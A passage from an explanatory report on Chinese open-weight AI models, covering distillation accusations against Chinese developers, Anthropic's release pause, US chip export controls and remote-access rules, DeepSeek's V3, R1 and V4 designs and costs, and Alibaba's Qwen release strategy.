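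The most detailed reply from an accused company came earlier, from DeepSeek, and concerned OpenAI. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in September 2025, the company said that it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers. It added that it had trained the underlying model on web text that included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Shao and Graylin defend the Chinese developers on other grounds, arguing that a shortage of the best chips forced them to design more efficient models.

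If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic found contained 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, they would total 80 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The exchanges would therefore amount to about half of one percent of one model's initial training text, and they cannot have supplied such a model's general knowledge.

But the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason or to work as an agent, need far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train a set of smaller reasoning models. By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were more than enough to teach valuable skills, while DeepSeek's 150,000 were modest. Anthropic could count only exchanges from the accounts it caught, so the true totals may be higher.

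Distillation also explains little of why Chinese models are cheap to use. It lowers a developer's research and data costs, but the cost of producing each token depends on the model's design and the chips that run it. Shao and Graylin's point about efficient design is a good answer to the charge that low Chinese prices prove copying, but not to the charge that copying improved the models' quality.

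Copying also cannot explain every close result. Fable 5 was only days old when GLM-5.2 came out, so if Z.ai trained its model on Claude's outputs, they came from earlier versions. Distillation probably shortens the time Chinese developers need to match a new skill, perhaps by months, and their own work probably accounts for most of the rest of their progress.

### When the best models are not on sale

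In November 2026 Anthropic added a warning to its filing that it "may imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, a threshold for when AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz had understood the October version to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

Anthropic then slowed some of its work unilaterally. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

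Customers can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but they can't buy Anthropic's next model until the company judges its filters good enough. Anthropic's staff may be able to use the new model in the meantime, including for research. Comparisons that use only public models would then show open-weight developers catching up, even if the gap between them and Anthropic's best internal model were growing.

The pause also strains Anthropic's finances. The company has to pay for most of its contracted capacity whether or not it has a new product to sell, and its customers have switched quickly to better models before. If OpenAI or Google keeps releasing models, each week of delay costs Anthropic more.

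A long pause in American releases would also help settle the argument about distillation, because outsiders cannot query an unreleased model. If Chinese models kept improving at the same speed during the pause, their developers were never relying heavily on American models' answers. A marked slowdown would support Anthropic's accusation, provided that Chinese developers had not lost access to chips at the same time.

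## United States export controls on chips and remote computing

On 19 November 2026, the same month that Anthropic paused its releases, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Chinese companies had been renting chips that they could not legally buy. The ban on buying dates from 2022, and Washington has since tightened, relaxed and again tightened it.

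### From a ban to paid licences

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to sell China the chips best suited to training AI, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. It would refuse applications by default. The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, one of these versions.

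The bureau closed that route in October 2023. Since then it has judged a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of calculations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 revision also extended controls on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A December 2024 revision added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

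President Donald Trump then changed direction, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the American government received a 25% share, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. Sales of each chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calculates that this would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast, remain banned.

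Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that Nvidia's income from China pays for American research. CNAS objects that the sales give away the main American advantage, since Chinese AI companies themselves name the chip shortage as their critical bottleneck. The argument about Huawei depends on its being able to replace the missing chips, and so far its output has been too small. Actual purchases could be far below the 900,000 ceiling, because China has its own import controls on Nvidia chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes Moonshot as having evaded both the Chinese and the American controls.

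### The rule that would have covered weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could import chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes could not import them. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double by making an agreement with the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

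The rule also created the first American licence requirement for model weights, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer would have needed permission to put a copy of such a model on a server in Brazil, for example. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a stronger one.

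A company could have avoided the licence by publishing its model to the whole world, including China, but OpenAI and Anthropic seem unlikely to have given up their main source of income to do so. The more practical effect of the exemption was that each stronger open-weight release would have reduced the number of closed models that needed a licence, so Chinese developers could have loosened an American export control by publishing better models.

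None of this took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The bureau formally removed the rule, including the export category for weights, only in November 2026. The department can still restrict a particular model at short notice, as it did with its June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5.

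In the eighteen months in between, companies were unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied, since the abandoned rule had rewritten it. Quartz (2026) cites Reuters reporting on whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 the bureau stated that the requirement had applied all along, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

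### Renting chips abroad

Even a strict ban on chip sales did not stop Chinese companies from renting access to the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Japan could therefore buy chips that Nvidia could not sell to Tencent, and Tencent could use them from China. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* describes such a contract, under which the Japanese company Datasection supplied 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips near Osaka for three years for more than $1.2 billion.

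In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. By early November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

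The bureau closed most of this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public can still comment on it. The rule leaves much of the old view of renting in place but controls the chips according to what a data centre does with them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required when a data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

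The licensing threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s or about 330 B200s. A Dutch data centre that rented 500 H200s to Moonshot, a total of 7.9 million TPP, would not need a licence, but it would need one if it added another 500. Splitting the chips between two sites would not avoid the requirement if the sites shared work as one system, because their totals would be counted together. Renting through a Singaporean subsidiary would not avoid it either, because the rule depends on the parent company's location.

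The Dutch operator must investigate who owns its customers, and so must the company selling it chips. Nvidia needs a licence to sell if it knows that the chips will serve a Chinese customer above the threshold. An operator that lawfully bought chips for Dutch hospitals needs a licence before it switches them to Moonshot. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide each application individually. It exempts recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

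The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end user is, because the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will go on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule could strengthen American cloud companies against local hosts in these markets.

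The pressure for the rule came partly from suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule came out, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

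The threshold affects training more than inference. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, while a company can spread inference over many small sites. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights fit in the memory of 16 H200s, so one data centre could run more than 40 copies for Moonshot without a licence. This is consistent with a prediction by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that Chinese developers may train at home and run inference overseas.

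### Longer gaps between releases

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the company's worst case, since the rule allows small rentals and some licences.

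The effect on quality would be substantial. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, and its lag has grown daily since. If Moonshot alone set the open-weight record, the average lag would be about 155 days with releases every six months and about 246 days with releases every twelve. These figures assume that each new model is still only 64 days behind at release, which is optimistic for a developer with fewer chips. Other Chinese developers could fill the gap, but many of them also rent computing abroad.

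Distillation offers a partial substitute for compute. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, a trend it links to the chip shortage (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the new rule or Anthropic's pause caused the slowdown.

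Congress may make the restriction more durable by writing it into statute. A new administration can drop its predecessor's rule with an announcement, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule, but it cannot drop a statute that way. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it is not yet law.

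### The gap in numbers

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put American companies' capital spending on AI in 2025 at $350 billion or more and Chinese companies' at under $40 billion. American spending has since grown quickly. Anthropic's compute bill alone reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of about $40 billion. That isn't directly comparable with the Chinese figure, which covers building and buying, because Anthropic mostly rents its chips.

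Renting also makes the official ratio misleading. When Tencent rents chips in Osaka, the capital spending is recorded as Japanese. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the November rule. That is nearly a third of the Commission's figure for China, although the contracts may run for several years.

Counting chips avoids this problem. The table converts several amounts into H200s by dividing their TPP by 15,800. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a post on a forecasting forum, gives the figures for OpenAI and the largest data centre. The Huawei figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, who told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

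| | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 760 |
| Chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 | about 2,000 |
| Tencent's rented chips near Osaka | about 34,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2025, at most | about 160,000 |
| The largest AI data centre, early 2026 | 470,000 |
| China's purchases under the January 2026 rule, at most | almost 900,000 |
| OpenAI's total, October 2025 | 1.1 million |

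If China bought everything the January rule allows, it would gain somewhat less computing capacity than OpenAI alone already had, but more than five times the capacity of the chips Huawei made in 2025. Supporters and opponents of the sales can both cite these figures.

The official figures leave out smuggling. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million H200s, allowing for cooling. If that is right, China has obtained as many chips despite the controls as the United States has agreed to sell there. This is one firm's estimate, but even half as many would be three times Huawei's 2025 output. The controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but not unavailable.

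### Does the shortage cause open release?

Many people attribute China's open-weight models to this chip shortage. A developer needs chips both to train its next model and to serve customers of its current one. If it has too few for both, it can publish the weights and let foreign hosts run the model on chips they bought legally. It gives up little, because it could not have served those customers anyway, and it gains users, a reputation and improvements made by outsiders.

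Some evidence is consistent with the idea that a shortage of compute encourages Chinese developers to publish their weights. DeepSeek stopped accepting new API payments for several weeks in February 2025 because its servers were overloaded, while other companies were already hosting its R1 model. The November rule adds a legal reason to publish. A Chinese developer that keeps its model closed needs rented compute to serve foreign customers on Nvidia chips, and renting above the rule's threshold now requires a licence. A European host that downloads the same developer's weights and sells the output to European customers supplies compute to those customers rather than to the developer, so the restriction should not apply. It is less clear whether the restriction applies to a host that shares its revenue with Moonshot.

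A shortage of compute explains why a developer would want others to run its model, but not why it would publish the weights. Anthropic was also short of compute in 2026, and it sells Claude through chosen cloud companies while keeping the weights private. Moonshot could offer Kimi to selected hosts on the same terms, but fewer would probably accept, because many foreign customers would not trust a closed Chinese model that they could not inspect or run themselves. That distrust would remain even if Nvidia could sell chips to China without restriction.

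Chip shortages do not consistently predict which companies publish their model weights. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have ample compute, and all three have released open-weight models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, faces the same controls as DeepSeek but keeps its main Doubao models closed. Those who attribute open releases to chip shortages can answer that ByteDance has less need of outside hosts because it has more chips than most Chinese rivals and a huge audience at home. Alibaba is harder for them to explain, because it runs China's largest cloud business and has still published hundreds of models, though it keeps some of its best ones closed.

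Open release in China also predates the chip shortage. Researchers at Tsinghua University, whose work led to Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the first chip controls. They had trained it on 768 Nvidia A100s. One research model is limited evidence, and its licence at first ruled out commercial use. But the surge in Chinese releases after the controls is also weak evidence that the controls caused it, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after them and set off growth across the industry.

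In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the ban on advanced chips as the company's main problem, ahead of money. He did not link the ban to DeepSeek's open releases, which he explained as a matter of culture and a way to attract talent. Because he spoke so openly about the chip shortage, he had little reason to hide any role it played in the decision to release models openly, though founders do have reasons to prefer a flattering explanation.

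The chip shortage probably reduces what companies lose by publishing their models, which they already have other reasons to do, above all to win foreign users from better-known rivals. Moonshot's licences will provide a test. Moonshot tightened its terms for companies that host its models when it released K3 in July 2026, at a time when, by Kratsios's account, it had access to Blackwell chips. If the shortage drives open release, Moonshot should ease those terms after the February 2027 deadline, when it will need hosts more.

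## DeepSeek: open weights under a shortage of chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that built strong open-weight models despite the American chip rules. Liang Wenfeng, who had made a fortune with the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023 and at first funded it without outside investors. In December 2024 the company released V3, which it trained on 2,048 H800s, the Nvidia chips with slower connections. It published most of its methods in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

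### Using 37 billion weights out of 671 billion

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer first relates each token to the tokens before it, a step called attention, and then transforms each token on its own. In an ordinary model, the second step uses all of its weights for every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers, it splits those weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token.

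*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 257 experts in each of these layers, with about 44 million weights apiece, or 11.3 billion in all. One expert processes every token. A small routing component scores the other 256 and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Each token therefore uses nine experts, with about 396 million weights in total. The whole model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, or 5.5%, for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be in memory.

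If routing sends most of the tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others wait. Earlier developers discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. The training software lowers the number slightly when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused.

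### Compressed memory and shorter numbers

When a model writes an answer, it stores data on every earlier token to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new one. With V3's dimensions, a conventional design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 400 gigabytes, the entire memory of five H800s. V3 instead stores a compressed version of 576 numbers and expands it when needed, which cuts the total to about 7 gigabytes. Many rival models already used simpler ways to shrink this data, so V3's advantage over them was smaller.

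DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles a chip's speed, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Software normally scales a large group of numbers so that the biggest one fits, and a single extreme value can push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the weights in blocks of 128 by 128, so an extreme value affects only its own block.

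The H800 also rounded too coarsely when it added up long series of 8-bit products. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the error reached nearly 2%. The company's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. In trial runs on smaller models, prediction error stayed within 0.25% of its level in 16-bit training.

None of this fixed the slow connections between chips, which a mixture of experts makes worse because tokens must go to experts on other chips. DeepSeek's chips could exchange 160 gigabytes per second within a server of eight but only 50 between servers. Without countermeasures, they would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the work so that a chip sent the results of one batch while calculating the next.

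### The $5.576 million figure

V3's initial training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and then training it to act as an assistant took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.576 million.

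Some people doubted that so few chips could have done the work. By a common approximation, training takes six calculations per token for each weight used. For V3 this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, or 340 trillion per second for each chip during the initial training. An H800 can in principle do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, so the claim is plausible because it requires only 17% of the chip's peak speed.

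*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite taking 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on H100s, which have faster connections. Llama is not a mixture of experts and uses all 405 billion weights for each token, also 11 times as many as V3. Since Meta trained on a similar amount of text, the mixture of experts could account for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours. The other methods mainly kept the H800's weaknesses from offsetting that gain.

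The price of V3's final training run understates the cost of building a company like DeepSeek. The company says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of a permanent stock of chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final run of a large model may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute, which would put V3's compute above $28 million. By 2026 DeepSeek reportedly had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Renting that many at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes would cost about $350 million a year.

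### R1 and its effects

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek made it by further training V3's base model, with rewards for correct answers to questions that software could check, such as mathematics and programming problems. OpenAI had shown the value of this approach with its o1 model but kept the weights and the full written reasoning private. DeepSeek published R1's weights, six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and a paper explaining the method, but not the training data. The MIT licence let anyone sell R1 or use its answers to train another model.

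The following Monday, Nvidia's shares lost $589 billion in value, according to the headline of Beliūnas (2026), *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, described the company that day as "laying waste to U.S. stocks". Many investors had concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, which assumed that people wouldn't use more AI as it became cheaper. But demand grew so quickly that Anthropic was still short of compute in 2026.

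R1 led several other Chinese developers to publish the weights of their leading models. Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would publish its next Ernie models, and it did so that June under the Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot, which had kept its main Kimi models closed, published K2 in July. Z.ai had published smaller models for years while selling access to its best one, and later that month it released its new flagship, GLM-4.5, under the MIT licence. Alibaba had already been publishing Qwen models since 2023, while ByteDance kept its leading models closed.

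Chinese companies and government offices also rushed to connect R1 to their own systems. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls much of this a fad and points out that DeepSeek earns nothing when customers run the free weights on their own servers. DeepSeek's business income comes from paying API customers.

### What the V4 generation changed

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, in two sizes.

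| | Total weights | Weights used per token | Share used | Tokens in initial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion |

V4-Pro has more than twice as many weights as V3 but uses only a third more for each token. The bigger change is in attention. V3 shortened the stored note for each token, and V4 also cuts the number of notes. Some layers merge the notes of neighbouring tokens and then use only the merged notes that seem most relevant. Others merge far more heavily but use all the merged notes. The model also keeps the notes for a small window of recent tokens unmerged to preserve their detail.

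According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when a text is one million tokens long, V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculations and 10% of the cache memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed to process each new token. V4-Flash needs 10% of the calculations and 7% of the memory. The savings are smaller for short texts, but software agents usually send long requests.

DeepSeek also changed the later stages of training. It trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, programming and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Later training can matter as much as a model's size. At the end of July, DeepSeek published an updated V4-Flash with the same design and said that, after additional training, it scored well above the preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several programming and agent tests.

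### What Liang told investors

In May 2026 Liang spent nearly four hours answering questions from investors before DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. A transcript leaked in July. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that speech recognition software produced the text, that names and numbers in it may be wrong, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. But Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused a further funding round because the leak frustrated Liang, which suggests the transcript is at least broadly genuine.

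Liang reportedly put China's compute at about 5% of America's. The US-China Commission's figures imply that China's capital spending in 2025 was up to 11% of America's. Both figures could be right if Chinese companies get less computing power for their money, as they do when they buy weaker domestic chips or smuggled Nvidia ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because it cannot get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

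Liang also told investors that China was six to 18 months behind the United States, and blamed a lack of compute rather than a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). DeepSeek's V4 paper had put the model about three to six months behind on reasoning tests. Liang may also have been counting American laboratories' unreleased models, which public tests don't cover.

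Another of Liang's answers complicates the claim that compute is the main cause. According to The Low Down's partial translation of the transcript, Liang said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were busy labelling data, which means preparing good examples for the later stages of training. Liang said time was the limit on this work, and neither money nor chips would speed it up.

### Four Huawei chips for one from Nvidia

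Liang said that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham tested this ratio with engineering estimates and found that it depends on the workload.

| Compared with one Nvidia GB300 | Ascend chips needed |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | about 2 |
| Inference | about 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | about 8 to 10 |

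Huawei's chips do better at inference than at training because generating an answer depends largely on how fast a chip can read the weights and notes from its memory. Training needs much more arithmetic, and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow connections and breakdowns do more harm. Liang's ratio is therefore fair for inference but far too generous for training.

DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that the company had used some of them to train the model. Neither Huawei nor DeepSeek has said at which stage, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek did V4's initial training on Huawei hardware. Cunningham estimates DeepSeek's current customer traffic at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. He calculates that 16,000 Ascends could handle all of it and much of the later training, since that consists largely of generating and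 grading answers.

The delivery company Meituan has come closer to showing that this is possible. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the account technically consistent and estimates that the run would have taken about 33 days. But LongCat performs at the level of cheaper American models, not the best ones. A Chinese cluster of the same size would need about 49 days for an initial training run on the scale of Kimi K3, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory do it in five.

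The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang called training on domestic chips a major priority and expected Huawei to start delivering suitable ones as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. But according to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support a domestic alternative. If the transcript is accurate on this point, DeepSeek's chip shortage was less severe than the export rules alone would suggest.

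### How published weights help chipmakers

A chip runs a model well only if someone has written fast routines for the calculations the model uses most. Thousands of programmers have done this for Nvidia chips over many years, using Nvidia's CUDA software. A Chinese chipmaker has far fewer programmers to start with. But if its engineers can download a popular model, they can run it on their own hardware, find the slowest steps and rewrite those first. They can also see what their next chip should be able to do.

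DeepSeek trains with an 8-bit number format that Huawei's older Ascend 910C cannot process directly, so engineers had to convert the model to a different 8-bit format to run it there. The newer Ascend 950 supports DeepSeek's format. V4 stores its experts as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic on current chips. DeepSeek calculates that future hardware could do these operations a third more efficiently. Any chipmaker can read this in the published paper and test it with the published weights.

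In August 2025 DeepSeek said that V3.1 used a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Shares in the chipmaker Cambricon rose to become the most expensive on the mainland Chinese market. Geopolitechs doubted that the statement meant DeepSeek had fully committed to Chinese chips, but thought Chinese models and chips were starting to be developed together.

DeepSeek could have given Huawei the weights privately, as Anthropic can with Amazon's chip designers, so publishing them matters more for smaller chipmakers without such an agreement and for outside programmers, whose improvements everyone can use. DeepSeek writes some of its routines in TileLang, a programming language meant to make it easier to move code between chips. Liang expects TileLang to cut the cost of adapting models to Chinese hardware. According to Caixin Global (2025), Huawei promised to open its chip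 software, CANN, by the end of 2025.

### Why DeepSeek says it publishes

The leaked transcript adds a commercial argument to the reasons Liang gave in 2024 for releasing open weights, which were culture and recruitment. Liang expects AI to make up perhaps a tenth of the economy, and thinks a company that tried to keep all of that for itself would meet enough resistance to fail. He therefore thinks sharing the gains improves DeepSeek's chances of reaching its goal, artificial general intelligence. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that Liang called this "restraint". Liang contrasted DeepSeek with Z.ai, whose open releases seemed reluctant to him.

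Liang also argued that publishing costs the company little. DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the cost of a server in ten months. A server that lasted five years would bring in six times its price, before electricity, staff and research. Liang claimed that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were several times higher, so other companies could not profitably sell the same model at DeepSeek's price. This cannot be true everywhere, since independent hosts sell DeepSeek's models. But a developer with the lowest running costs has less to fear from hosts than one that relies on a high price.

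DeepSeek's behaviour is better evidence of its strategy than the transcript of the investor meeting, where a company has reason to make its strategy sound good. It has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, while Moonshot has added restrictions for hosts. Liang also claimed that doubling the API price would nearly double income, because customers would hardly use less, and that DeepSeek had once cut a new model's price to a quarter, to cheers from the staff. A company seeking only to maximise current profit would not have made that cut. DeepSeek's strategy will be tested when the new shareholders want a return. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang expected to keep even the most advanced models open.

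### Did scarcity produce the efficiency?

Liang thinks the chip shortage at least partly explains DeepSeek's efficiency. He said of American companies and cost control that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". Meta's decision to train Llama 3.1 405B as an ordinary model, using 11 times the chip-hours of V3, fits this explanation. So do the parts of V3 designed for slow connections, such as the four-server limit, since a company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to invent them.

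But the main ideas are older than the shortage and came largely from companies with plenty of chips. Google published work on very large mixtures of experts in 2020 and used the design for Gemini 1.5 in early 2024. The French company Mistral released Mixtral, also a mixture of experts, in December 2023. Nvidia built support for 8-bit training into the H100, which it announced before the first export controls. Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both released in 2025, are mixtures of experts too. Meta may have followed DeepSeek's example, but Google's work came earlier. Every developer that serves millions of customers wants cheaper inference, whether or not it can buy more chips.

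The industry would probably have adopted mixtures of experts and low-precision training without a chip shortage. The shortage gave DeepSeek a reason to combine them early and put unusual effort into the details. It also held the company back, because DeepSeek needed chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Liang told investors that even the gap in talent existed mostly because Chinese researchers had fewer chances to run experiments.

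Publishing the methods limits how far they can help China catch up. An American laboratory can read the same papers and apply the methods to a much larger stock of chips. If V4's attention method cuts the computation needed to process long texts by three-quarters for DeepSeek, it can do roughly the same for OpenAI, and the ratio between their computing resources does not change.

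## Alibaba's Qwen: open small models and a closed flagship

DeepSeek has published the weights of every main model since R1. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, has usually published the weights of its small and medium models and sold the largest, called Max, only as a service. In August 2026 it published the weights of a Max model for the first time, but in November it sold the next one, Qwen4-Max, only as a service.

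### Which models Alibaba publishes

腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, traces the division between open and closed models to Qwen's first generation, when Alibaba published Qwen-72B and kept another large model closed. Alibaba also kept Qwen-Max closed in 2024 and Qwen2.5-Max in 2025. The table combines the closed models since September 2025 with the open ones on Qwen's own list of releases.

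| Model | Release | Total weights | How customers get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | more than 1 trillion | service only |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion | download, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (eight models) | February–March 2026 | 0.8 to 397 billion | download, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6 (two models) | April 2026 | 27 and 35 billion | download, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | service, or download of a reduced version under a custom licence |
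| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | download, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | service only |

Even the one open Max model differs from the version Alibaba sells. Qwen describes the downloadable model as text-only, and it always reasons before it answers. The paid version also accepts images, can skip the reasoning and takes prompts of up to a million tokens by default.

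Few people could run the model anyway, because it takes up 2.4 terabytes at one byte per weight. That is slightly more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia B300 chips, so it needs at least two eight-chip servers. Storing each weight in half a byte lets it fit on one.

### Small models from Qwen, large ones from DeepSeek

According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, while DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion. Qwen's lead comes from very few models. Six of the smallest of the 66 Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

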